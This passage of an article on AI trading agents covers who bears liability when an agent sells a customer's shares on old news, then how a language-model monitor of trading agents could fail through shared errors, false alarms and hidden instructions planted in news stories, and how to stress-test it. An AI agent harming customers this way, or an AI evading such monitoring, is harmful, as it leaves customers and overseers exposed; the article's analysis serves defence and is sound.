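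They also leave its central question open, as elmerdata.ai points out, because it isn't clear who "deploys" an agent that a customer connects to a broker. Suppose an agent mistakes an old news story for a new one and sells a customer's shares at a bad price. The broker can point to its warning that it doesn't supervise outside agents, and the developer can say that it never handled the order. That leaves the customer responsible, who agreed to the terms but may have been asleep and probably knows the least about how the agent works.

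A sensible rule would give each party responsibility for what it can control. The broker sees every order and could enforce a maximum loss or position without understanding the model. The developer can test how the model responds to old or false news. The customer can decide how much money to risk. When a broker builds the agent into its own app, as Robinhood began doing in September, the broker has deployed it, so responsibility is much clearer under Atkins's principle.

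### AI that monitors trading AI

If one person can't watch eight agents properly, a firm may be tempted to add a ninth to watch the others. An AI monitor doesn't get bored, and it can read far more than a person. At Citigroup, a language model could have grouped the covering desk's 284 alerts and compared the total with the client's request. Ordinary code could have done the grouping and adding, but a language model is well suited to reading the request and working out what position it called for.

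A language model that takes five seconds to answer is too slow to stop a fault like Everbright's, so hard blocks still have to come first. The model can then look for orders that are within every limit but don't make sense.

The greater danger is that the monitor and the trading agent make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 of an agent's 10,000 orders are seriously wrong. In tests with randomly chosen errors, the monitor catches 90% of them, so the firm expects ten to get through. But the agent's real errors are the ones a language model failed to avoid, and a monitor that is also a language model may fail to detect them. If the monitor misses 60 of the 100, six times as many get through as the firm expected.

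If the monitor also flags 1% of the 9,900 good orders, it raises 99 false alarms alongside the 40 errors it catches. More than two-thirds of its alarms are then false, and the person who receives them may start dismissing them.

The FMSB's list of possible future risks includes a related danger, that flaws could spread between AI systems with similar techniques or training data. Buying the monitor from a different supplier may not solve this, judging by Ross and colleagues' tests of model similarity.

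Giving the monitor different information from the agent probably helps more. If both read a false headline, both may conclude that selling is sensible. A monitor that sees only orders, positions, limits and the fund's written purpose can't be misled by the headline, and nobody can use a news story to give it hidden instructions. It would sometimes flag a sale that the news justified, and a person could then decide.

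Mannix (2026) argues in *Why AI agents are like staff you can't trust* that risk managers need a more adversarial approach to generative AI because its behaviour is uncertain. A firm could apply this to a monitor by planting errors the trading agent has made before, along with new ones designed to fool the monitor, and counting how many the monitor misses. A firm that tests only with typing mistakes and absurd prices will overestimate the monitor, because simple code already catches those.

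The monitor could safely be allowed to pause a slow purchase, but not to raise a limit or restart an agent. Even pausing can do harm if many firms use similar monitors and these all stop the firms' market makers after the same headline. The monitor therefore needs its own named owner, who should not be the person whose agents it watches.
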